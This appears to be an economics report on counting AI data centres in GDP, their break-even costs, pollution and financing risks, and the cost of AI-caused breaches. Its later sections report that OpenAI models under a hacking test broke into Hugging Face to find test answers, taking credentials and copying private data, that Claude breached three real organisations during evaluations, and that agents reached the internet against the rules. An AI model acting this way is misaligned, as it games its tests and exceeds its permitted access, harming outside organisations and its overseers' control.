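A data centre also affects GDP after it opens, through the computing it supplies. The way the accounts treat that computing depends on who buys it and why. Carpinelli and colleagues give examples:

| Use of computing or AI services | Treatment in GDP |
|---|---|
| A consumer buys a ChatGPT subscription | consumer spending |
| OpenAI trains a new model on Amazon's cloud | investment in research and development |
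| The US Department of Defense runs its models on Microsoft's cloud | government spending |
| A foreign company uses a Google data centre in the United States | exports |
| A US company subscribes to ChatGPT for its staff | business cost, no direct effect |

Like any business tool, the subscription in the last row affects GDP only through what the company produces with its help.

Model training counts as investment only if the developer records it as research. If OpenAI spends $100 on cloud computing to train a model and records it that way, GDP includes the $100 as investment. If it spends the $100 answering consumers' questions, GDP includes only what consumers pay for their subscriptions.

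US statisticians treat data less consistently. They count a database as an asset if a company buys it, but not if the company compiles it for its own use. Since 2025, international standards have recommended counting such data as an asset too. BEA has made experimental estimates but has not yet changed its accounts. Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026) calculate in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* that the change would have raised average annual US growth by 0.08 percentage points between 2002 and 2024. The new asset would exclude data used in research, so it would probably leave out much of what AI developers collect to train their models.

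Services from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as investment in the centres does, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. They assume that the centres run near full capacity, that prices hold and that final users buy much of the output. As a partial check, they measured the value added of technology industries in the first half of 2025, which captures services as well as investment. Those industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, slightly more than technology investment did after subtracting imports. But the industries also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

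### Why GDP cannot show whether a data centre was worth its cost

Suppose American firms build a data centre for $100. It lasts five years, and consumers pay $25 a year for its services, with no running costs. GDP includes $100 in the year of construction and $25 in each of the next five years, or $225 in all. Subtracting $100 of depreciation leaves $125. If the data centre stands empty, GDP still includes the $100 for construction, because the builders did the work. Depreciation eventually cancels out that $100, but statisticians spread it over the data centre's expected life, and GDP never subtracts it.

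Model training raises the same problem. Nobody buys a model that a developer trains for its own use, so statisticians value the work at what it cost. A $1 billion training run therefore adds the same amount to GDP whether the model sells well or proves useless, provided the computing and staff are American.

A loss on imported equipment may not show up in GDP. If a company imports $100 of chips and never switches them on, investment and imports cancel out and GDP does not change, even though the company has paid foreign suppliers for nothing. If the same chips earn $300 from customers, GDP is also unchanged in the year they arrive. The growth figures for 2025 and 2026 show that Americans produced buildings, software and research for the AI boom. Whether those assets are worth their cost depends on what they earn and what else the money could have produced.

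## When a single data centre creates value

A data centre creates value if its services are worth more than everything used to build and run it. Whether it does depends heavily on how long its chips stay useful and how much of its capacity customers pay for. For illustration, an imaginary data centre costs $10 billion, with $6 billion spent on equipment that lasts 5 years and $4 billion on buildings and power supply that last 20.

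### What the data centre must earn

Suppose the investors could earn 8% a year on other projects of similar risk. The data centre breaks even if the present value of its earnings, after running costs such as electricity and repairs, equals what it cost. The level yearly sum that recovers a cost *K* over *n* years at an interest rate *r* is

yearly sum = *K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

Equipment: $6 billion × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) = $1.50 billion a year

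Buildings and power: $4 billion × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) = $0.41 billion a year

The data centre must therefore earn about $1.91 billion a year. Dividing the cost of each asset by its lifetime gives only $1.4 billion a year, which would return the investors' money without compensating them for the wait.

Unused capacity raises the break-even price. If customers rent only 60% of the data centre, that 60% must still bring in $1.91 billion, so prices must be set at a level where the data centre would earn $3.18 billion if fully rented. The table shows what a full data centre would have to earn at break-even prices.

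| Life of the equipment | All capacity rented | 80% rented | 60% rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.74 billion | $3.42 billion | $4.56 billion |
| 5 years | $1.91 billion | $2.39 billion | $3.18 billion |
| 6 years | $1.71 billion | $2.13 billion | $2.84 billion |
| 8 years | $1.45 billion | $1.81 billion | $2.42 billion |

Interest rates matter much less than chip life. Raising the interest rate from 8% to 9% increases the $1.91 billion to $1.98 billion, while shortening chip life by two years increases it to $2.74 billion.

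The calculation also assumes that earnings stay level and that the buildings remain in demand. If newer chips cut the equipment's earnings by 20% a year, the data centre has to earn $2.57 billion in its first year. If nobody wants the buildings once the first set of chips is obsolete, the data centre has to recover the whole $10 billion in five years, which takes $2.50 billion a year.

### Current rents and chip lifetimes

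Rents in late 2025 were far above the break-even level. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, of which $3 million is for the rack and the rest is for land, buildings, power and cooling. It costs about $190,000 a year to run. In October 2025, cloud companies quoted rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack. At those prices, a fully rented rack would repay its cost in five to nine months, which the economists round up to about a year to allow for costs they could not measure.

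Assuming the same lifetimes and interest rate as for the imaginary data centre, a rack needs to bring in about $1.1 million a year to cover its costs, including running costs. That is a sixth of the lowest quoted rent, so an owner who rented out half the capacity at a third of that rent would break even.

A payback of one year is probably too optimistic for the average data centre. Quoted prices are for customers who rent by the hour, and large customers negotiate discounts. The estimate also leaves out management and cloud software costs. Carpinelli and colleagues' figures suggest a longer payback. Large technology companies made $245 billion of capital investments in 2024, while the three largest public clouds earned about $350 billion over the latest four quarters from all their services, including AI. Even if that revenue had grown by 30%, the increase would be only about $80 billion.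 A typical payback of one year should have produced a much larger rise, even though some of the investment went on other things and companies such as Meta mostly use their data centres themselves.

High rents also don't prove that the final users gain. For example, investors cover part of OpenAI's computing bill, so a data centre can earn a good return from OpenAI even if ChatGPT's users would never pay the full cost of what they use.

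Five years is a reasonable assumption for chip lifetimes. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the chips in a French public supercomputer do intensive work for five to six years, then lighter work for several more. The supercomputer's power equipment lasts 25 years and its cooling system 20. But a public laboratory can keep using chips that a commercial owner would replace, because it does not have to compete for customers with owners of newer chips.

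Resale prices reflect that competition. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of computing on second-hand chips, tracks two Nvidia models. The A100 cost $12,000 in May 2020 and sold for $1,900 in March 2026. The V100's price fell from $10,000 in May 2018 to $60. An owner who depreciated the A100 evenly over six years would have valued it at about 3% of its original price by March 2026, but buyers still paid 16%. The V100's price shows that a chip may be worth very little after two more years. The A100's price may also be partly due to the shortage of newer chips, which may not last.

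### The same data centre in GDP and in a cost-benefit account

Net domestic product (NDP) is GDP minus depreciation. Suppose American firms make the whole data centre, it earns exactly the $1.91 billion it needs, and statisticians depreciate it by the same amount each year. Running costs aside, the national accounts would show the following.

| $ billion | Construction year | Each of the next 5 years | Six-year total |
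|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +10.00 | +1.91 | +19.55 |
| Depreciation | 0 | −1.40 | −7.00 |
| NDP | +10.00 | +0.51 | +12.55 |

A cost-benefit account of the same six years comes to zero:

−$10 billion + $7.63 billion + $2.37 billion = 0

Here $7.63 billion is the present value of five years' earnings. The $2.37 billion is the present value of the buildings, which can house new equipment for another 15 years. Benefits to users beyond what they pay would be added to this total, and harm to outsiders subtracted.

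GDP counts the construction as output, but a cost-benefit account subtracts its cost because the builders' time and materials could have produced something else. The data centre is worth $10 billion only because of the services it will sell. An analyst who added the building's $10 billion value to the $10 billion present value of its services would report $20 billion of benefits from a project that does no better than the alternatives.

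NDP removes the double counting over time. By the end of the six years, it includes $9.55 billion of services and $3 billion of buildings that haven't worn out. But NDP doesn't subtract the return investors could have earned elsewhere. If the data centre earned $1.5 billion a year, it would still add $100 million a year to NDP, even though investors would earn $410 million a year less than they could have elsewhere. If the equipment comes from abroad, GDP and NDP rise by only $4 billion in the construction year, but statisticians still subtract depreciation on the full $10 billion.

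Depreciation matters even more for the models that run in data centres. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. The typical leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year, mostly to newer rivals. The paper estimates that of every $100 spent on new models, only $14 to $25 adds to the value of the stock of models, and the rest replaces value that older models have lost.

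These rates apply to shares of a fast-growing market. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year, so the dollar revenue of models still on sale after a year had hardly fallen. Large firms that have built a model into their systems also switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers. A data centre doesn't become obsolete when the model it runs does, because its owner can load a new model.

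### The case for counting construction as a benefit

The wages and profits from building a data centre benefit the people who receive them, but investors pay out the same money, so only part of it is a gain to society. If an electrician earns $120,000 building a data centre and would have earned $100,000 building flats, the gain is $20,000. The other $100,000 reflects the work the electrician would have done on flats.

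The gain is much larger if the electrician would otherwise have been unemployed. If the electrician values the free time at $30,000, society gains $90,000. In a deep recession, it would be right to treat much of the wage bill this way.

The United States had plenty of construction work in 2026. In October, Baker described widespread reports that businesses could not find construction workers, a shortage Baker attributes to the AI boom and partly to deportations. Investment in structures other than data centres had been falling since the start of 2025, and inflation-adjusted spending on non-computing equipment had barely risen in two years. *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Pantheon who called the decline in other equipment investment "worryingly broad-based".

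This pattern is consistent with AI taking workers and materials from other projects, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed. Tariffs or weak demand could also have reduced other investment. For example, housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Rainey attributes the fall to data centres squeezing out home building, while Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blames high mortgage rates.

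The two explanations overlap if borrowing for data centres pushes up interest rates. The rate on ten-year US government debt rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026. Baker reports the common view that AI spending caused most of the rise but doubts it, because investors may instead have come to expect higher rates from the Federal Reserve. Baker thinks competition for workers and chips matters more. The timing is a reason for some caution about blaming interest rates for the fall in housing, since housing had fallen in six of the previous seven quarters but most of the rise in mortgage rates came in the last two months.

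Higher interest rates hurt housing more than data centres. A rise from 6% to 7% adds about 11% to the payments on a 30-year mortgage, while a one-point rise adds less than 4% to what the imaginary data centre must earn. If AI borrowing raises rates, home buyers will probably cut back long before AI companies do.

The $10 billion cost already includes what the workers and materials would have earned elsewhere, so only the surplus that displaced investment would have created should also be subtracted. If a lost house would have cost $300,000 to build and been worth $330,000 to its buyer, the additional loss to society is $30,000. When the boom drives up chip prices, the extra money other buyers pay is mostly a transfer to chip makers, though the part that goes to foreign manufacturers is a loss for the United States.

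Power and grid equipment may outlast the data centre's tenants, so it is reasonable to count the value that remains when they leave. The example already does this by assuming a 20-year lifetime, which lowers the required earnings from $2.50 billion a year to $1.91 billion. But the equipment has to be useful to someone else in the same place. A substation near a growing city probably will be, but a cooling system for dense racks of AI chips has few other uses.

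Investors' judgment is better evidence than any of this. They have studied the project closely and would not spend $10 billion unless they expected at least $10 billion of present value in return. However, their expectation is an estimate of the services' value, so adding it to the value of the services customers later buy would count the same value twice. The estimate can also be wrong, and it leaves out harm to outsiders.

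Investors may also count business taken from rivals as part of their return, though it is no gain to society. Zhang and colleagues find that this doesn't necessarily lead companies to invest too much in AI models. They calculate that a developer takes about $75 of business from rivals for every $100 of benefit buyers receive without paying for it, so developers earn less than the value they add. The result assumes a particular pattern of demand and fixed prices among rivals. It also applies to AI models, whereas a data centre that rents out standard chips may offer customers less benefit beyond what they could get elsewhere.

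### Pollution, emissions and electricity bills

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates that generating electricity for about 2,800 US data centres caused $24.6 billion in damage in 2025. Muller estimates each facility's electricity use from its capacity, assuming it runs at 55% of full load, and multiplies the result by the average emissions rate of power plants in its region. Muller then uses a model of how pollution spreads to estimate the number of early deaths, and values each death at about $10 million. Climate damage, valued at about $190 per ton of carbon dioxide, makes up 80% of the total.

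The carbon price is the largest source of uncertainty. The total falls to $9.9 billion at $50 a ton, and it rises to $33.6 billion if data centres run at 75% of full load. Average emissions may also be a poor estimate of what a new data centre adds. Existing nuclear plants and wind farms would have run anyway, so the extra electricity may come mostly from gas or coal.

Most of the damage comes from data centres' work on things other than AI. Muller attributes $3.7 billion of it to AI, according to TechBriefly's *data center pollution costs could hit 25 billion as energy needs soar* (2026). AI's share will probably grow, because the data centres planned in 2025 would add another $21 billion of damage a year across all uses.

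Muller's total is about $98 per megawatt-hour of electricity. At Carpinelli and colleagues' costs, a $10 billion data centre would hold about 2,200 racks. Based on their figure for the electricity bill, the racks would use 1.8 to 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year, depending on the local price. The damage would be roughly $180 million to $250 million a year, so for society to break even, the services would have to be worth about $2.1 billion a year instead of $1.91 billion. At the lower carbon price, the damage could be as little as $70 million a year.

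Data centres that generate their own power can do much more harm to their neighbours. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre near the Mississippi-Tennessee border. Satellites showed that nitrogen dioxide around its gas turbines between April and July 2026 was about 49% above the average for the previous two years. About 116,000 people live in the most affected area, two-thirds of them in Tennessee.

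The researchers estimate that the turbines cause 4.4 early deaths a year, which they value at $49 million in 2019 dollars. More than 80% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi, whose regulators authorised the turbines. Using a newer study of how fine particles affect health would nearly double the estimated number of deaths. The estimate covers only particles that form from the turbines' nitrogen oxides, and leaves out childhood asthma, ozone and the particles that the turbines emit directly.

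It also leaves out climate damage. The emission figures imply that the turbines produce about 590 megawatts on average. If they emit half a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a year's emissions would cause about $490 million of damage at Muller's carbon price, ten times the damage to health. The data centre would have caused part of that damage even if it had used electricity from the grid.

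The damage to health is small compared with the cost of such a data centre, but much of it could be prevented cheaply. Nearly all of it comes from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, which turns nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. Over 30 years, fitting new turbines with this treatment would prevent damage worth about 1.5 times its cost. It seems a poor investment only if regulators count just the benefits during a turbine's temporary stay at one site, or ignore deaths in other states.

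*Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) notes that most data centres also keep diesel generators for power cuts. Muller's estimate covers power plants but not these generators, which pollute the air nearby.

Evidence on household electricity bills is much weaker. The Environmental Health Project's *The Health Risks of Data Centers* (2026), a leaflet from an advocacy group, warns that some residential rates could rise by up to 25% without strong regulation. That figure is an upper limit for some places, so it can't be used to calculate a national total.

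Higher bills are also only partly a cost to society. Suppose a new data centre raises a household's monthly bill from $150 to $165. If the $15 goes to the owners of existing power plants, who can now charge more, it is a transfer. If it pays for new power lines that only the data centre needs, it is a real cost that the data centre has passed on to other customers. If the data centre paid for those lines, its own costs would already include them.

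### Who bears the loss if earnings disappoint

Suppose the imaginary data centre earns only $1 billion a year for five years, and the buildings keep their value. The data centre is then worth $6.37 billion, so $3.63 billion of the investment is lost. If the owners borrowed $5 billion, they bear the whole loss. If they borrowed $8 billion, they lose their own $2 billion and the lenders lose the other $1.63 billion. Borrowing can spread this initial loss to people who never chose to invest in AI, but it does not change the size of the loss.

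In November 2026 the Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, more than double the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. This figure covers their whole business, so it does not measure their spending on AI, let alone their possible losses.

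The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on its chips. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. The financing is opaque partly because cloud companies often finance data centres through separate legal entities and promise to cover some of their losses. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much a company would owe if AI revenue fell short of expectations.

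The Bank fears that investors who lose money on AI shares might have to sell other assets, including government bonds. If that raised borrowing costs or led banks to lend less, sound businesses with no connection to AI would cancel projects. The lost output would be an external cost of the boom. So far the effects on other markets have been limited. The Bank also acknowledges that AI investment has supported global growth. It has not estimated how likely a crisis is or what one would cost.

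## The cost of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and the models were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so its losses are an external cost. Neither company has published a total cost, but their disclosures show what it would have to include and who would pay for each part.

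### What the models took

According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the break-in lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several passwords and keys that its services use. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the AI models behind the breach ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset.

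The models also used an account on each of four other online services, and an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. They gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

Hugging Face still has the data that the models copied, so unless someone misuses the copies, most of the cost is the work the breach created for other people.

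### The account, line by line

| Cost | Who pays | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Hugging Face, OpenAI, the other services | none |
| Repair | Hugging Face, OpenAI, a software supplier | none |
| Replaced credentials | Hugging Face and its users | none |
| Lost business | Hugging Face | none |
| Customers' own checks | Hugging Face's users | none |
| Legal costs | OpenAI, state governments, a non-profit that sued | none |
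| Later precautions | mostly OpenAI | none |

**Investigation.** Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, and its own staff worked around the clock. Staff time is a cost even if the payroll doesn't rise. Hugging Face reduced the cost by using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that it says would usually take days. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour.

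Hugging Face closed the flaws that the models had used and rebuilt the affected machines. A supplier fixed a flaw in software that OpenAI was running. The rebuilding is a cost of the breach, but the flaws already existed and would have needed fixing once anyone found them, so only the extra expense of fixing them in an emergency should be counted.

**Credentials and customers' checks.** Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has 18 million users and 200,000 business customers. If staff time costs $100 an hour, each hour the average business customer spent on checks would add $20 million. This could be one of the largest costs of the breach,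 or close to nothing if most customers ignored the advice.

**Lost business.** On 3 September, less than eight weeks after the break-in, Nvidia announced it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Investors had valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023. Forlini suspects that publicity from the hack helped attract the offer. The sale is evidence against a large and lasting loss of customers, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, since nobody knows what Nvidia would have paid without the breach. If some customers did move to a rival, the rival would have gained most of what Hugging Face lost.

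**Legal costs.** Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). OpenAI pays for its own lawyers, and taxpayers pay for the states' lawyers. Any fine would be a transfer rather than a net cost to society.

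After the breach, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models as a precaution and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI reports "significant cost and delays" but gives no figure. If a developer spent $20 billion a quarter, precautions that took up only 1% of that would cost $200 million.

Some of this spending would have happened without the breach. OpenAI attributes its new safeguards partly to the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, the model it was about to launch. IBM (2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 85% of organisations intended to raise security spending after learning how well frontier models can hack. The delay to Astra was also limited, as OpenAI launched it by 3 September, less than seven weeks after discovering what its models had done.

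The closest thing to a published total is a Fortune headline from 7 August. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) puts the cost to OpenAI in the "millions". That figure is too vague to include in the account, and it leaves out what others paid.

### The request for $100 million of computing power

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for full records of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, which Hugging Face's community would use to build cyber defences. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, calls this an invoice but explains that Delangue did not want cash. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July.

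The $100 million is therefore the proposed size of a defence programme, not an estimate of damage. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) quotes Delangue's argument that an unprecedented attack "deserves an unprecedented response". That argument would be just as strong if Hugging Face had lost $1 million or $50 million. The company's annual recurring revenue had only recently passed $100 million, according to *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). Damage of $100 million would equal about a year's sales, and the company has disclosed nothing that suggests a loss on that scale.

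If OpenAI did provide the computing power, the resources used to supply it would be a cost. That cost could be well below $100 million if that figure is based on the price customers pay. The benefit would depend on how well the new defences worked.

### The September lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. Hugging Face did not sue, and Delangue said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

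Many injury and copyright claims put a price on the harm, but the non-profit's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The non-profit wants a court order barring OpenAI, including its AI agents, from accessing computers without authorisation. It also wants the court to prohibit unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

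The non-profit is suing on the grounds that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. If it did, that is another small cost to an outsider. The complaint also cites a California law that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted on its own. That law could decide who pays for the damage in later cases, but it would not change the amount of damage.

### Anthropic's three breached organisations

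OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

- At the first organisation, Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
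- The second was a security company. Claude had put malicious software online, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to the company, and Claude took credentials from it.
- At the third, Claude broke into an application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic gives no cost for any of the break-ins. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed them, so a survey of breach costs in June would have recorded nothing for either. They could start spending on investigation and repair only after Anthropic contacted them. Figures based on known breaches leave out cases like these. They can also rise when companies get better at detecting breaches, even if there are fewer break-ins.

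### IBM's averages

The Hugging Face breach has no published cost, and an average is an uncertain substitute. IBM puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, and of an AI-enabled breach at $6 million, based on breaches at 602 organisations worldwide between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the study, and IBM, which sells security software, sponsored it and analysed the results. IBM's announcement does not explain how the researchers calculated the cost of each breach or whether they included costs to customers.

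Neither average is a good estimate of what the Hugging Face breach cost, because the AI-enabled attacks in the study were mostly impersonation with faked audio or video and malware made with AI's help, and none was a test that got out of control.

The gap of about $1 million does not show what AI added to the cost of a breach either, because attackers who use AI may choose different victims. About 62% of the AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, especially finance and energy, where the average breach costs $6.3 million and $5.2 million respectively. If 62% of AI-enabled breaches cost $5.75 million, the midpoint of those figures, and the rest cost $4.99 million, the average would be $5.46 million. That would account for nearly half of the gap even if AI did not change the cost of any attack.

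Victims who investigate thoroughly are also probably more likely to discover that the attacker used AI, and thorough investigations cost more. The $4.99 million figure is an average over all breaches, including AI-enabled ones, so it isn't the cost of an attack without AI.

Even a perfect comparison of similar victims would leave out attacks that happened only because of AI. If an attack using AI caused $6 million of damage, the amount AI added depends on what the criminals would have done without it. If they would have caused $5 million of damage by hand, AI added $1 million. If they could not have attacked at all, it added the full $6 million. If they would have caused the same damage anyway, it added nothing. The study doesn't show how common each case is.

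Companies that used AI and automation in their security work had breach costs almost $2 million lower on average, but the same caution applies here, because those companies may also have had better security teams to begin with.

### When a few losses are very large

If 99 breaches cost $1 million each and one costs $400 million, the average is $4.99 million, the same as IBM's. That is about five times the cost of each smaller breach and far below the cost of the largest.

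As with the value of AI to its users, the average is still the right basis for a total, provided that the sample contains its fair share of very large losses. A survey of 602 breaches may not. Suppose that one breach in 1,000 costs $10 billion. Those rare cases add $10 million to the true average cost of a breach, twice the whole of IBM's figure. The chance that 602 randomly chosen breaches include none of them is

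0.999⁶⁰² ≈ 0.55, or 55%

So the survey would probably miss them, making its average far too low. If it did include one, that case would raise the average by almost $17 million, and the result would be too high. Estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime have the same weakness if they multiply an average loss by a number of attacks.

Unreported small losses can also distort an average. A headline by Pogorelec (2026), *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, describes a loss about 1% as large as IBM's average. A survey that covers only incidents a company considers serious enough to call a breach will leave out many losses of this size, so its average will be too high for AI incidents in general.

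### How to value a near miss

OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot". The confirmed damage was small, but the breach gave people reason to revise their estimates of how likely a much larger loss is.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that AI developers' controls are weak and a 90% chance that they are sound. With sound controls, the chance of a breach like this one is 1% a year, and the chance of a $10 billion loss is 1 in 10,000. With weak controls, the chances are 20% and 1 in 500. Then a breach happens. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the controls are weak is now

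(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.69

| | Before the breach | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that controls are weak | 10% | 69% |
| Yearly chance of a $10 billion loss | 0.029% | 0.141% |
| Expected loss per year | $2.9 million | $14.1 million |

The expected loss rises almost fivefold, however little damage the breach did. These inputs are invented, and different ones would give a different result.

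The extra $11.2 million a year belongs in the estimate of expected harm from AI, not in the cost of the Hugging Face breach. The danger was just as great before the breach, but the analyst had underestimated it. If OpenAI then buys precautions, the analyst should count their cost plus the remaining risk. Adding their cost to the full $14.1 million would include risk that the precautions had removed.

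The warning from a near miss can even be worth more than the near miss costs. If precautions costing $5 million a year brought the expected loss back down to $2.9 million, they would save a net $6.2 million a year. But OpenAI could have had much of this warning without the damage. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents (AI models working on tasks by themselves) communicating and reaching the internet against the rules, and OpenAI now says it should have responded faster to some early signals.

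How far to raise the estimate depends on how close the breach came to something worse. The models attempted about 17,600 actions in and around Hugging Face's systems, and most failed. According to a Hugging Face employee quoted by Forlini, every destructive command they sent to its cloud services was a simulation. That makes it less likely that a similar accident would be destructive. It is much less reassuring about criminals, who could run the same commands for real. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

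The breach is also weaker evidence about products on sale than about tests, because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers. When it repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI has since added monitoring that it says would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. If that is right, the risk from its tests may now be lower than it was in June, even though most people's estimate of it has risen.

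The lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence of safety, because few break-ins by AI agents are known. The known victims include Hugging Face, the Modal customer and Anthropic's three organisations. Constantin reports that the September lawsuit adds the software registry RubyGems and Australian government websites. Even if one in ten such break-ins led to disaster, there would be a 35% chance of getting through ten without one. A longer record would be far more informative. If 10,000 comparable breaches had occurred and only 1 in 3,000 led to disaster, there would be a 96% chance of having seen at least one. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of AI agents misbehaving, but many of these may be trivial, and they can't count as evidence of safety until the companies publish how far each one went.

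## AI's share of the worldwide cost of cybercrime

Unlike the Hugging Face breach, which has a detailed public record, most cybercrime consists of much smaller losses that nobody investigates, so researchers estimate the total from surveys and crime reports. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They are 90% confident that the true figure is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Their total covers all cybercrime, whether or not criminals used AI, and they leave AI's contribution to later research.

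### How GovAI reached $500 billion

The basic calculation adds up the losses from every type of crime:

total cost = sum of (potential victims × share who become victims × average loss)

The number of potential victims is easy to find, but the share who become victims is harder to estimate because many never report the crime. The average loss is also hard to estimate because a few very large losses can dominate it.

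Lukosiute and colleagues at GovAI reviewed 27 estimates, ranging from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Other organisations had published seven of them, and they calculated the remaining 20 from other people's data. They then combined the three sources they trusted most.

| Part of the total | Source | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken from individuals | survey of about 10,000 American adults, 2020 | $200 billion |
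| Money taken from organisations, and repair | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses, 2025 | $200 billion |
| Prevention | market research on security spending, 2024 | $100 billion |

In the UK survey, 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost files, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That comes to about $726 for every business with employees, including those that lost nothing. The researchers scale it up to the world:

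$726 × 3 × 1.4 million businesses × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $176 billion, or roughly $200 billion

The factor of 3 converts the cost of a business's worst incident into a year's total, the 1.8 adds the public sector, and the 32 is the ratio of world GDP to UK GDP. The researchers acknowledge that the 3 is a guess. If a business's other incidents cost nothing, the result would be about $59 billion. If an affected business reports roughly 20 attacks a year and all were as costly as the worst, it would be about $1.2 trillion. The 1.8 is probably too high, because it uses government spending as a share of GDP, and much of that spending goes to pensions and benefits rather than running hospitals and offices.

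In the American survey, six types of crime cost the average adult $49 a year. The researchers adjust this for inflation and for the types of crime that the survey left out, then multiply by the adult population and the ratio of world GDP to US GDP:

$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

Nearly four-fifths of the $49 comes from bank and card fraud, though only about 1% of respondents, or roughly 100 people, lost money to it. The 0.30 is also uncertain. It means that the six types made up 30% of crimes against individuals, as they did in complaints to the FBI in 2019. GovAI's report gives a share of 14% for 2024, after rapid growth in investment and cryptocurrency scams. Using 14% would raise the money taken from individuals to about $440 billion and the overall total to about $740 billion. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's figure for scams worldwide in 2024–25 is $442 billion,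 according to *Tracking the unseen* (2026), a report from the UN crime research institute UNICRI. The match with the $440 billion may be a coincidence, but GovAI's $200 billion for individuals could well be too low.

Market researchers estimate that worldwide security spending in 2024 was between $155 billion and $244 billion. To estimate the cost of prevention, Lukosiute and colleagues start with $200 billion and assume that half of it pays for repair after attacks, a cost the UK survey already covers.

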